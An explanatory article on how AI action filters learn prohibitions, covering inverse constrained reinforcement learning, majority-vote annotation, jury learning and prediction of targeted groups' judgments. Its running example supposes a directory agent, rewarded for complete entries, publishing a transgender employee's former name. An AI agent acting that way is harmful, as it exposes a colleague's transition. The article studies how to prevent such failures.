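# Learning what AI must not do from the people it would harm: jury learning, group weighting and direct elicitation

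## How an AI learns what is forbidden, and how a minority's prohibitions get lost

AI agents carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as editing records, sending messages, spending money and running code. Most of their training concerns how to do these things well, but they also need prohibitions, which are rules against taking an action regardless of what the action would gain. An action filter is the component that blocks forbidden actions before the AI carries them out. Developers can write some prohibitions by hand, but many others depend on context or on the circumstances of people the developers have never met. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn those prohibitions from human conduct and judgment.

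Suppose an AI agent compiles an office's staff directory and is rewarded for complete entries. One employee is a transgender woman whose personnel file still contains the name she used before her transition. Publishing that name would reveal her transition to the whole company. She and other transgender staff are the affected group, meaning the people the AI's action would harm. They are also a small part of any population the agent is likely to learn from, and most of their colleagues have never had reason to consider whether a former name should be published.

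### Learning a ban from conduct

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations by people who already obey the rules. It assumes the reward is known and looks for bans that would explain why these people earned less than they could have. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the quickest route crosses the lower of two bridges. An expert takes the upper bridge because, in the real world, a lion occupies the lower one. The learner's simulator has no lion, so the expert appears in the demonstration to give up reward for no reason, and the algorithm infers that the lower bridge is off limits.

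The algorithm learns in rounds, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, it finds the most rewarding route that its current bans allow, then bans a part of that route that the demonstrators avoided. It stops when its route matches theirs.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the inference mathematically. A ban C is a set of pairs (s, a), each made of a situation s and an action a. The ban acts as an action filter, which removes action a from those available in situation s whenever (s, a) is in C. The filter also removes any action that is certain to lead to a situation with no permitted actions.

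To choose among possible bans, the method assumes that people favour courses of action with higher rewards but don't always pick the best. A course with total reward R has probability e^R / Z, where Z is the sum of e^R over every course the rules allow. A ban removes courses from that sum, which lowers Z and makes the remaining courses more probable. But if the ban covers something a demonstrator did, that person's conduct gets probability zero. The best ban therefore excludes as much high-reward conduct as possible without excluding anything a demonstrator did.

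Suppose five clerks each handle the transgender colleague's entry. Publishing the name on file earns a reward of 4, and asking her first, which delays the directory, earns 1. With no ban, the model gives asking first a probability of e/(e + e⁴), or about 4.7%. A ban on publishing raises that to 100%. If all five clerks ask first, the ban makes their conduct about four million times more probable, and the algorithm adopts it. If four ask and the fifth publishes, the ban gives the fifth clerk's conduct a probability of zero, so the algorithm cannot adopt it. Scobee and Sastry note that every demonstration must respect a constraint perfectly, or the method may learn a less restrictive one. In an office where most clerks copy whatever the file contains, the algorithm cannot learn the ban.

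Later methods can learn soft constraints, which tolerate a few breaches. Each undesirable action has a score, and a soft constraint allows such actions as long as their expected total score stays under a positive limit. Anwar and colleagues set the limit at zero, which gives a hard constraint that the agent may never break. Only a hard constraint counts as a prohibition here, because a soft one would let the directory agent publish some former names if it did so rarely.

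Conduct also provides no evidence about actions that people never had the chance to refuse. If none of the clerks' tasks could have led to such a file, banning publication removes nothing from Z and so doesn't make the clerks' observed conduct any more probable. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that when two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, the data can't show which is right. They also describe the opposite error, in which an algorithm forbids everything the expert did not do instead of only what is unsafe. Their remedy is to collect demonstrations of many different tasks in the same environment, to cover more of it. That should help with their example of breaking plates in a kitchen, since any kitchen task offers the opportunity. It helps much less with a file that few clerks will ever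 open.

### When demonstrators follow different rules

So far we have treated the clerks as one kind of person, but real recordings mix people with different aims and scruples. Liu and colleagues sort the methods for handling this by whether the demonstrators share a constraint or each type has its own.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all groups share the same prohibitions. Its algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, then looks for prohibitions that make every group's behaviour more probable. The algorithm was tested on a small grid where one simulated expert preferred to walk on grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Given ten routes from each expert, it correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also banned some ordinary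 squares that neither expert had happened to cross. In a separate set of 50 runs, about 13% of the squares it banned were open.

The assumption of a shared constraint is sensible for physical limits such as water, but it prevents the algorithm from learning a minority's prohibition. The algorithm considers banning only squares that no expert visited, so it never considers a square that one group treats as forbidden and another crosses freely. The user must also fix the number of groups in advance, and a wrong number can merge distinct behaviours into one distorted preference.

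If the rules themselves differ between groups, the algorithm has to separate the groups before it can infer their rules. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) mixed demonstrations from two types of simulated robot with opposite no-go zones. In one environment, a method that fitted a single constraint to the mixture broke one type's rule in every trial and the other type's rule in half of them. Their own method, which first works out which type produced each demonstration, broke neither. It did less well with a walking robot, breaking the two rules in 31% and 25% of trials, compared with 100% for both methods that fitted a single constraint.

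The separation works only if the groups behave differently, which Qiao and colleagues assume. They also start by treating all types as equally common, which is wrong for a group of one in ten, although a long enough recording would probably outweigh that assumption. A more basic problem in the office is that the affected people are mostly not the demonstrators, since transgender staff seldom compile the directory. They object to what other people do to them, and no algorithm that sorts clerks by type will find that objection in the clerks' conduct.

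People also reveal objections by how they treat someone who breaks a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn from such treatment. A newcomer agent joined a debate in which the established agents all followed a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble". When the newcomer broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." When it complied, they shared their reasoning, which improved its answers to hard exam questions. The 48 norms were deliberately arbitrary so that they could not have appeared in the models' training data.

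The newcomer mostly failed to follow the norm when it had only a memory of the last ten debates to go on. This was true even when it ran on a stronger model from the Claude Sonnet line, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Adding a component to work out the norm helped a good deal, though how much varied by norm and model. The agents that did pick up the rule also tended to copy individual members' quirks, which nobody enforced. They kept doing so when Wynn and colleagues capped answers at 200 words and made imitating the quirks a disadvantage. Like the learners that banned the grid squares nobody crossed, these agents did not reliably tell habits from rules, which look alike from outside.

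These norms concerned wording and protected nobody from harm, so applying the result to an agent's harmful actions is an extrapolation. The setting also made the norm easier to learn in one respect, because every established member enforced it every time. An agent would have far less evidence to learn from if only one colleague in ten would object, and perhaps only in private.

### Learning a ban from labels

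The more common approach is to ask people, called annotators, to label examples, for instance as harmful or acceptable. A developer shows each example to several annotators, keeps the label that most of them chose (the majority label), and trains a classifier on the results. This classifier can serve as the action filter.

Voting makes sense when the annotators are all judging the same fact. If each of five annotators is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Voting also removes much of the spam and inattention that are real problems in paid labelling work. But the same arithmetic pushes any view held by fewer than half of the annotators towards zero in the final labels, whether or not that view is mistaken.

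Suppose transgender people make up 10% of the annotators on whom the directory agent's developer can draw. Of these, 90% would forbid publishing the former name, and so would 20% of everyone else. Overall support for a ban is then

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, or 27%.

If the developer picks five annotators at random from a large pool, a ban needs at least three votes. The chances are:

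- exactly three votes: 10 × 0.27³ × 0.73² ≈ 0.1049
- exactly four votes: 5 × 0.27⁴ × 0.73 ≈ 0.0194
- all five votes: 0.27⁵ ≈ 0.0014

These probabilities add up to 0.1257, so a majority forbids the action about 12.6% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent's training data marks the publication as acceptable, and the likely outcome is a wrongly permitted action, one that the system allows but the affected group forbids. Adding annotators makes this error more likely. With 25 annotators, the chance of a ban falls to about 0.7%, and if the entire pool voted, the majority would certainly permit the action.

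The percentages are invented, but similar gaps appear in real data. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and describes a practice that still largely treats disagreement as noise to remove. It cites a finding that annotators flag hate speech significantly more often when it targets their own racial identity. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well majority labels represent individual annotators. For eight yes-or-no labelling tasks from three text datasets, it scores each annotator's agreement with the majority by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the disgust task, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3, and in the sentiment task, about a third of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement.

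Some of those people may just have been careless, but carelessness is a less natural explanation for the differences between groups. In the sentiment data, average agreement with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a small but statistically significant gap. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found differences between groups when it compared models of individual demographic groups' safety labels with a model of the majority label. It concludes that a system trained on the majority label would not learn that certain groups consider some samples harmful.

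Nearly all of this evidence concerns text, so it is unclear how far it carries over to an agent's actions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset, HateXplain, and suggests that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on the inputs where confidence is least warranted. The paper hypothesizes that the same is true of safety classifiers and of the reward models that score an AI's outputs during training, but leaves this for others to test. It also acknowledges that, with three annotators per post, a lone dissenter may have misread the post.

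*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule forbids. Someone might agree that a directory entry reveals a former name and still hesitate to forbid it. Labels of harmful text may therefore be a poor guide to how many people, in the affected group or outside it, would support a ban on the matching action.

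### Three ways to lose an objection

The 12.6% figure combines panels with very different compositions. Sorting them by how many members of the affected group they happen to contain shows where the ban fails.

| Group members among the five annotators | Share of all panels | Chance that the majority forbids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| One | 32.8% | 16.5% |
| Two | 7.3% | 41.4% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 82.5% |

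The first reason a minority's prohibitions get lost is that developers ask too few of its members. In 59% of panels, nobody from the group takes part. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to two practices. Labelling platforms draw on unrepresentative pools (American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young), and developers assign only a few annotators to each item, which makes it less likely that any of them has the relevant background. Only one of the 1,481 annotators in the sentiment dataset reported a non-binary gender identity, and Prabhakaran and colleagues had to leave that person out of their comparison, along with every other group of fewer than 50.

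Better recruitment would not be enough. If the developer reserved one of the five seats for a member of the affected group and filled the others from outside it, the chance of a ban would rise only to 16.5%, because the other four annotators would usually outvote the objection. The counting rule is a second cause of loss, and proportional recruitment cannot remove it, since even a perfectly representative panel is 73% in favour of publication. This matters most where the minority has the better information. An annotator who sits far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but Fleisig and colleagues argue that a member of an affected community may know more about the example than the rest of the panel, in which case the average judgement may be the prejudiced one. A remedy has to keep track of who objected, as jury learning does when it predicts each annotator's label and lets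 a chosen mix of annotators decide.

The third cause is that an unusual action may never be shown to an annotator, so nobody votes on it. Suppose that a decision about a former name comes up once in every 100,000 office tasks, and that the developer draws 20,000 tasks at random for labelling. There is about an 82% chance that the sample contains no such case. The classifier must then extrapolate from the most similar labelled examples, which here are thousands of ordinary directory entries that everyone, including transgender annotators, marked as acceptable. Current labelling practice probably makes such omissions more likely. Munir and colleagues describe pipelines in which automatic filters select examples before any person looks at them, and people only spot-check machine-made labels because the data run to millions of items.

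Reserved jury seats and different voting rules don't help when no one has labelled an action, so some researchers ask the people whom rare actions would harm about those actions directly. Learning from conduct has the same gap. If a clerk has never opened a certain kind of file, the clerk's conduct can't show a refusal to publish its contents.

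## Jury learning: predicting each annotator and choosing who sits in judgment

Majority labelling merges the question of what each annotator thinks of an example with the question of whose opinion should count. The makeup of the labelling pool determines whose opinion counts, often without anyone having considered it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) separates the two questions. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new example. Whoever deploys the system then describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system labels the example using the predicted labels of annotators who fit that description.

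For the staff directory, the developer could reserve jury seats for transgender annotators even though they make up only 10% of the pool, and even if none of them has seen the entry being judged. The jurors never meet or deliberate, and most never learn of the case.

Other classifiers preserve disagreement by predicting what share of annotators would object. In the directory example, such a classifier would correctly predict that 27% of annotators would forbid publishing the former name. But 18 of those 27 percentage points come from people outside the affected group, and a pool in which no transgender annotators objected could produce the same figure.

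### How the model predicts one person's label

The design borrows from recommender systems, which predict how much a viewer will like a film, usually from other viewers' ratings of it. A new comment has no ratings, so a content filter has to start from the text. BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and comments with similar content get similar numbers. The network learns a second embedding for each annotator from the other comments that person rated. It also learns a shared embedding for each group the annotator belongs to, such as a race, a gender or a political affiliation, from the ratings of all the group's members.

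The network joins these embeddings end to end and passes them through layers that multiply features together, because the effect of an annotator's characteristic depends on the comment. Being religious, for example, may change how someone rates a joke about a church but not an insult about football. A second set of layers picks up less regular patterns, and the network outputs a single predicted rating. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. After two passes over the data, Gordon and colleagues freeze the language model, since such models quickly overfit, and train the rest for eight more.

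Most annotators in their dataset rated only 20 comments, which is too few to show much about a person's standards. The group embeddings compensate by letting the model learn from similar people's ratings, while the annotator embedding captures how a person differs from the group. But the model may rely too heavily on those ratings and replace an unusual person's view with the view of people who merely share their group labels. Gordon and colleagues raise this risk, particularly for small groups.

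### From predicted labels to a verdict

Given a jury description such as "six women", the algorithm fills the seats at random from the annotators who fit, predicts each juror's rating and takes the mean. It does this for 100 juries and uses the median of their means as the verdict. When the labels are yes or no, each jury decides by majority instead. The median limits the influence of an unlucky draw and of a few annotators whom the model predicts badly, but it offers little protection if the model errs in the same direction about most annotators. The system can also report the share of juries that reached the same verdict, say 85%, as a measure of uncertainty.

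In the directory example, 90% of transgender annotators and 20% of everyone else would forbid publication. Suppose the annotator model predicts all of them correctly, the jury has twelve seats, and a ban needs more than half of the votes. If the developer reserves five seats for transgender annotators, the expected number of votes to forbid is

5 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.2 = 5.9.

With six reserved seats, it is

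6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.6.

Half of the jury is six votes, so one seat decides whether the agent may publish the name.

| Seats reserved for transgender annotators | Expected votes to forbid | Juries with at least seven such votes |
|---|---|---|
| One (roughly proportional) | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| Five | 5.9 | 30.1% |
| Six | 6.6 | 52.4% |
| Seven | 7.3 | 76.2% |

The ban is fragile at six seats because only 52.4% of juries reach seven votes. In about three runs out of ten, the median of a sample of 100 juries would go against the ban. A modest prediction error would also reverse the result. If the model put transgender annotators' support for a ban at 80% instead of 90%, six seats would yield an expected 6.0 votes, and only about 35% of juries would forbid. A developer who wants the ban to hold reliably would reserve seven seats, giving a tenth of the pool 58% of the weight. The algorithm applies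 that weight but does not determine whether it is right.

### Seats that depend on the case

Gordon and colleagues let the jury's composition vary with the case. Giving seven seats to transgender annotators makes much more sense for a question about a former name than for one about publishing an employee's medical leave. Their sample code keeps six default jurors and chooses the other six based on the text. It adds six women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and six Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In their hypothetical example, the founder of a news-sharing site and members of her community agree to give four of the twelve seats to whichever group a story's news category concerns.

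A rule of this kind protects a group only in the cases its author foresaw. For example, the directory developer might reserve seven seats for transgender annotators whenever a personnel file lists two different first names. That rule would not help the employee in the example if her file held only her former name. Gordon and colleagues suggest using topic modelling, which sorts texts by subject automatically, instead of keywords. Other researchers have built models that predict which group an example would harm.

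The developer may also want to know how close a verdict was. Gordon and colleagues answer this with a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the decision. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k holds now and s_k the score the model predicts for that group. The jury's score is then

v = (Σ p_k s_k) / 12.

Suppose v is too low for a ban. The algorithm looks for a new allocation p* that minimises

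Σ (p_k − p*_k)²,

subject to three conditions: the new seats add up to twelve, no group has a negative number of seats, and the new score exceeds the threshold. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a sum of squares under linear conditions, and standard software can solve it. Because the differences are squared, the program prefers to spread a change over several groups. Taking four seats from one group adds 16 to the total, while taking two from each of two groups adds only 8.

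In the directory example, the scores are 0.9 for transgender members and 0.2 for the others, and the threshold is 0.5. A jury of 12 with one transgender member scores 3.1/12, or about 0.26. To reverse its verdict, the number of seats reserved for transgender members, x, must satisfy 0.9x + 0.2(12 − x) > 6, so x > 5.14 and six seats are needed. Five more seats must therefore go to transgender members, and the sum of squared changes is 5² + 5² = 50. If the jury already had five transgender members, one more would be enough, and the sum would be 2. Transgender staff could learn from that result how narrowly their objection had failed. A company that found a ban inconvenient could run the same calculation in reverse to learn which seat to take away.

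### The toxicity ratings

Gordon and colleagues tested all of this on toxic comments, so applying it to an agent's actions is an extrapolation. Their ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 17,280 American workers on Mechanical Turk and asked each to rate at least 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. The dataset contains 107,620 comments with five ratings each, on a scale from "not at all toxic" (0) to "extremely toxic" (4).

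Kumar and colleagues included more disputed comments than a random sample would. They scored comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw, and drew most heavily from the score ranges in which a pilot group had agreed least. In the resulting dataset, the five raters gave identical ratings to only 15% of comments. Results from these data therefore probably overstate how often the choice of jury would matter on an ordinary feed.

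About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+. With other traits held constant, their odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. The odds were also higher for people who had been targets of toxic content (1.48 times) and for people who considered religion very important (1.84 times those of people who considered it not important). If raters were assigned to comments at random, about 42% of comments had no LGBTQ+ rater, so the verdict of any LGBTQ+ juror on those comments has to be predicted.

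The ratings also gave an early sign that group membership explains only part of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold at which existing classifiers label a comment toxic. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%.

### How well the model predicts people

Gordon and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on 5,000 held-out comments with 24,545 individual ratings. A pooled model, which used the same language model but made one prediction per comment for all annotators, was off by 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The full jury-learning model was off by 0.61. A version given each annotator's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from including the annotator's identity.

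| Annotators | Error of the pooled model | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The pooled model was much worse at predicting the judgments of Black annotators than those of any other racial group in the comparison, and jury learning nearly closed the gap. This is the paper's strongest evidence that modeling each annotator individually captures judgments that a pooled model misses, at least for a group with 1,774 members in the test data.

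The test of whole juries was more limited. No comment had twelve ratings, so Gordon and colleagues used 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten annotators as a jury. The model's prediction of the jury's mean rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. The result shows that errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average. But each jury was made up of whoever had rated the comment, so the test doesn't measure accuracy for a jury on which a small group holds half the seats.

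Predicting individual annotators has since become a standard research task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a public competition, asked entrants to predict the label that a particular annotator, known only by an ID, would choose. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, lists models that learn an embedding for each annotator as one of three main families.

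Later tests of the 2022 architecture have been mixed. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt it with a newer language model and compared it with several rivals on five datasets, including one of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues, the data on which it had first succeeded. One likely reason is that the network learns nothing specific to annotators missing from the training data, and only 40% of the annotators in that test appeared there, compared with 85% to 92% for the other four datasets.

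Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found the same limit in a different kind of model. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to predict individual ratings in five tasks. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, and giving it the annotator's ID improved them much more. Neither helped for annotators missing from the training data. The demographic details had mainly improved predictions for people with a unique combination of traits, for whom the description worked like an ID. A developer therefore can't fill a jury seat just by describing a transgender woman of a certain age and education, because the model needs examples labelled by the real person it is predicting.

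It's also unclear whether the group embeddings contribute anything once the model knows the individual. Gordon and colleagues compared their full model with one that had only group information, but not with one that had only individual information. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) made that second comparison in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using the toxicity ratings and a different architecture. Adding layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model of individual annotators did not significantly improve its predictions, and layers for randomly assigned groups did about as well. Jury learning would still need group information to decide who may fill which seat, even if that information added nothing to the predictions.

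A more serious problem for minorities is that models tend to predict dissenters less well. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* The algorithms included other models of individual annotators, but not jury learning. The more often a person disagreed with others who rated the same text, the worse the algorithms predicted that person. On a scale from 0 to 4, one standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.4 to the mean squared error. The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference.

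Some of those dissenters were probably careless, which makes their answers inherently hard to predict. The study also counted anyone with unusual opinions, whether or not they belonged to a demographic minority. Still, a developer reserves a seat for someone because they expect that person to disagree with the rest, and in the directory example an error of ten percentage points in predictions about such people was enough to lose the ban.

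### The juries that moderators chose

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 Discord and Reddit moderators. Each saw a sample of comments from a hypothetical platform and filled the twelve seats of a jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers 16 juries and excludes the other two because the moderators who chose them had used the option "Other" to mean "anyone".

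The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the annotator pool would supply on average, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Gordon and colleagues found that switching from the pooled model to a moderator's jury flipped an average of 13.6% of decisions between toxic and non-toxic. The comments whose verdict changed tended to be more divisive. Two randomly drawn annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

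The 13.6% of decisions that changed may not all be improvements, because the experiment did not ask the people whom the comments targeted whether they preferred the new verdicts. The changes could include wrongly banned comments as well as objections saved from removal. They also cannot all be attributed to the moderators' choices. The pooled model is a different and less accurate predictor, so some verdicts would presumably have changed even with a jury that matched the annotator pool. Running jury learning with such a jury would have separated the two effects.

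The evidence that the system represented the chosen jurors faithfully is stronger. Gordon and colleagues compared its predictions with the real ratings of annotators who fitted the moderators' specifications and found an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the pooled model.

The diverse juries that moderators preferred would not have protected the transgender employee. If two of a jury's twelve seats went to transgender annotators, the expected number of votes to forbid would be 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.8, short of the seven required for a ban.

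### Who controls the jury

Jury learning moves power from the labelling pool to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could leave out a relevant group on purpose, or seat racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They defend the method as a fairer procedure but do not promise fair outcomes. As a remedy, they propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other compositions in a public version of the tool. They compare the resulting debates to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has removed jurors on forbidden grounds.

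A court can enforce a Batson challenge, but jury learning does not require a company to publish its jury or listen to complaints about it. Publishing the jury would still improve on majority labelling, in which the developer may not know that a group has been outvoted. If staff could see that the directory agent's jury had no transgender members, they would at least know to ask for some.

Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could use the jury to avoid taking a position, then blame it for an unpopular decision. They reply that the organisation deploying a classifier remains responsible for what it decides. That principle is reasonable, but regulators, courts and customers have to enforce it. The platform also chooses which cases go to a jury and how much weight the verdict carries, so a published list of seats shows only part of its influence.

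Small groups face a more practical obstacle, because the interface does not accept any group with too few annotators to fill the sampled juries, and the practitioner is told to collect more data. This prevents a handful of people from standing in for everyone like them, but the smallest groups get no seats until someone pays to recruit more of their members. Gordon and colleagues had to drop an average of 4% of the juror descriptions that moderators requested because the dataset had too few matching annotators. When Orlikowski and colleagues drew 5,002 annotators from the toxicity data for their 2023 experiment, only 23 were non-binary. Their models' accuracy for those 23 people varied so much between runs that it would be hard to say how accurate any model was for them.

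Many datasets don't record who the annotators were. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying labels, could not test jury models because its data had only counts of labels. But when a dataset does record identities, attackers may be able to recover private attributes from it. Gordon and colleagues propose warning annotators and studying techniques that hide individual records. This risk is a particular problem for the directory agent, because the company would need a list of its transgender staff to seat them on the jury. A leak of that list would do the same harm as publishing a former name.

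### Language models as jurors and as defendants

A developer who can't recruit enough members of a small group might ask a language model to answer in their place. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They asked each model to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without an instruction to answer as someone of a given gender, age, race or education. They then compared the spread of the model's predicted ratings with the group's real ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

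Asking models trained to follow instructions to answer as a Black annotator reduced their match with real Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The models seem to have exaggerated a real difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, while the request raised the models' ratings by 0.080. An artificial juror of this kind would tend to wrongly ban actions on the group's behalf. Models without instruction training did move closer to every group when given a profile.

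Xu and colleagues were more positive about ratings from language models playing demographic roles. The ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings, generally with no gap between dominant and minority groups. The difference may be partly because they measured the error of individual ratings rather than how a role shifts a model's answers. They too advise against replacing people's judgments with such ratings.

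Language models can also be the subject of a jury's decision. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system in which a language model proposes several responses and a jury chooses among them. Each juror is a small reward model, which scores responses as one particular annotator would. All jurors share a set of basic scoring functions, and an annotator's personal model is a weighted mixture of them, so adding a new juror requires only a few comparisons from that person. Every juror ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. (Researchers also use "jury" for a panel of language models that grade other models' work. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) scores such a panel against the average of human ratings, so it makes no attempt to represent particular people.)

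Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators with values typical of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On most questions, juries from different centuries chose different responses. The voting rule mattered more when the jury was mixed. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but a jury drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two of the rules selected one response for the mixed jury and the other two selected another. The annotators were artificial and the questions few, so the experiment shows only that the jury's composition and the voting rule can affect the result.

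Freedman's system is closer to an action filter than a toxicity classifier is, because the jury judges what the AI is about to do. But the vote always selects one of the candidates. If every directory entry the model proposed contained the former name, even a jury made up entirely of transgender annotators would publish that name. To enforce a prohibition, the jury would also need the option of rejecting every candidate.

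## Predicting how the group that would be harmed will judge

In jury learning, someone must decide in advance whose judgment a case calls for. That person may not recognise which group a text attacks, or may choose jurors likely to share their own view. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice with a system that predicts which group a text would harm, then how members of that group would rate it. They give the targeted group's judgment special standing because its members would bear the harm and probably know most about it. In the staff directory, such a system would have to connect a former name with transgender people without a written rule about names.

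### Two models in sequence

To identify which group a text targets, Fleisig and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Social Bias Frames, a dataset in which people had named the groups targeted by each hateful text. The model generates the group's name as free text because people attack many groups, most of which appear rarely. A lookup table then maps variants such as "Latinx folks" and "Hispanic people" to a single name, and the system searches the annotators' descriptions of themselves to find members of that group.

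A second model learns to predict ratings from the same toxicity ratings as jury learning, but it represents each annotator by a description in ordinary English. The description gives the annotator's survey answers, such as which kinds of site they use and whether they consider toxic comments a problem, then their age, race, gender, politics and similar details. The comment follows, and RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, processes the whole text. Ordinary wording lets the model use associations from its pre-training, though some may be stereotypes.

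When the model was given only the comment, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.88 points on the five-point scale. Adding either the demographic details or the survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating of the people a comment targeted fell 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. It fell less, from 0.96 to 0.80, when the group did find the comment offensive, and these are the cases that matter most for a prohibition.

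The model's predictions for transgender annotators were among its worst, with an average error of more than 1.24 points. Its predictions for non-binary annotators were among its best, with an average error under 0.66, so belonging to a small minority doesn't by itself explain the error. A model with such large errors for transgender annotators would be a weak guide to whether transgender staff would forbid publishing a name.

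Identifying the target was also difficult. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand and found that the model had named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and was at least partly right for 81%. When a comment targets several groups, the system pools all their members, which can again let a larger group outweigh a smaller one. If a comment attacks both Black people and transgender people, the Black annotators will usually outnumber the transgender ones, and the average will mostly reflect their ratings.

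### Separate parts for each group

When the input describes the annotator, the language model has to infer how the annotator's identity and the text interact. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built that interaction into the model's structure using multi-task learning (MTL), in which one network learns several related tasks at once. Each task is to predict how one group of annotators judges texts about one target group.

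The obvious design gives every such pair its own prediction head, the final part of the network that turns a representation of the text into a label. With four annotator groups and four target groups, that makes 16 heads. With 50 of each it makes 2,500, most of which would have almost no examples to learn from. Gupta and colleagues instead learn the effect of the annotator's group and the effect of the target group separately, then add them. For a text x, an annotator group a and a target group t, the model computes

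z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t.

Here h(x) is a list of numbers that represents the text, e_a and e_t are learned embeddings of the two groups, and W_a and W_t are matrices that convert those embeddings to the same length as h(x). Each annotator group has one head, g_a, and each target group has one head, g_t. The model adds their scores and turns the total into probabilities for the possible labels y, which are toxic and non-toxic:

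f(y | x, a, t) = softmax[g_a(z) + g_t(z)].

Fifty annotator groups and fifty target groups now need only 100 heads.

Adding the effects still lets the model capture, to some extent, a reaction that is specific to one pair, such as Asian annotators being unusually sensitive to comments about Asian people. Every head receives the combined representation z, so the head for Asian annotators can respond to the change that an Asian target makes in z. It is probably less flexible than a dedicated head would be, but it can learn from far more examples.

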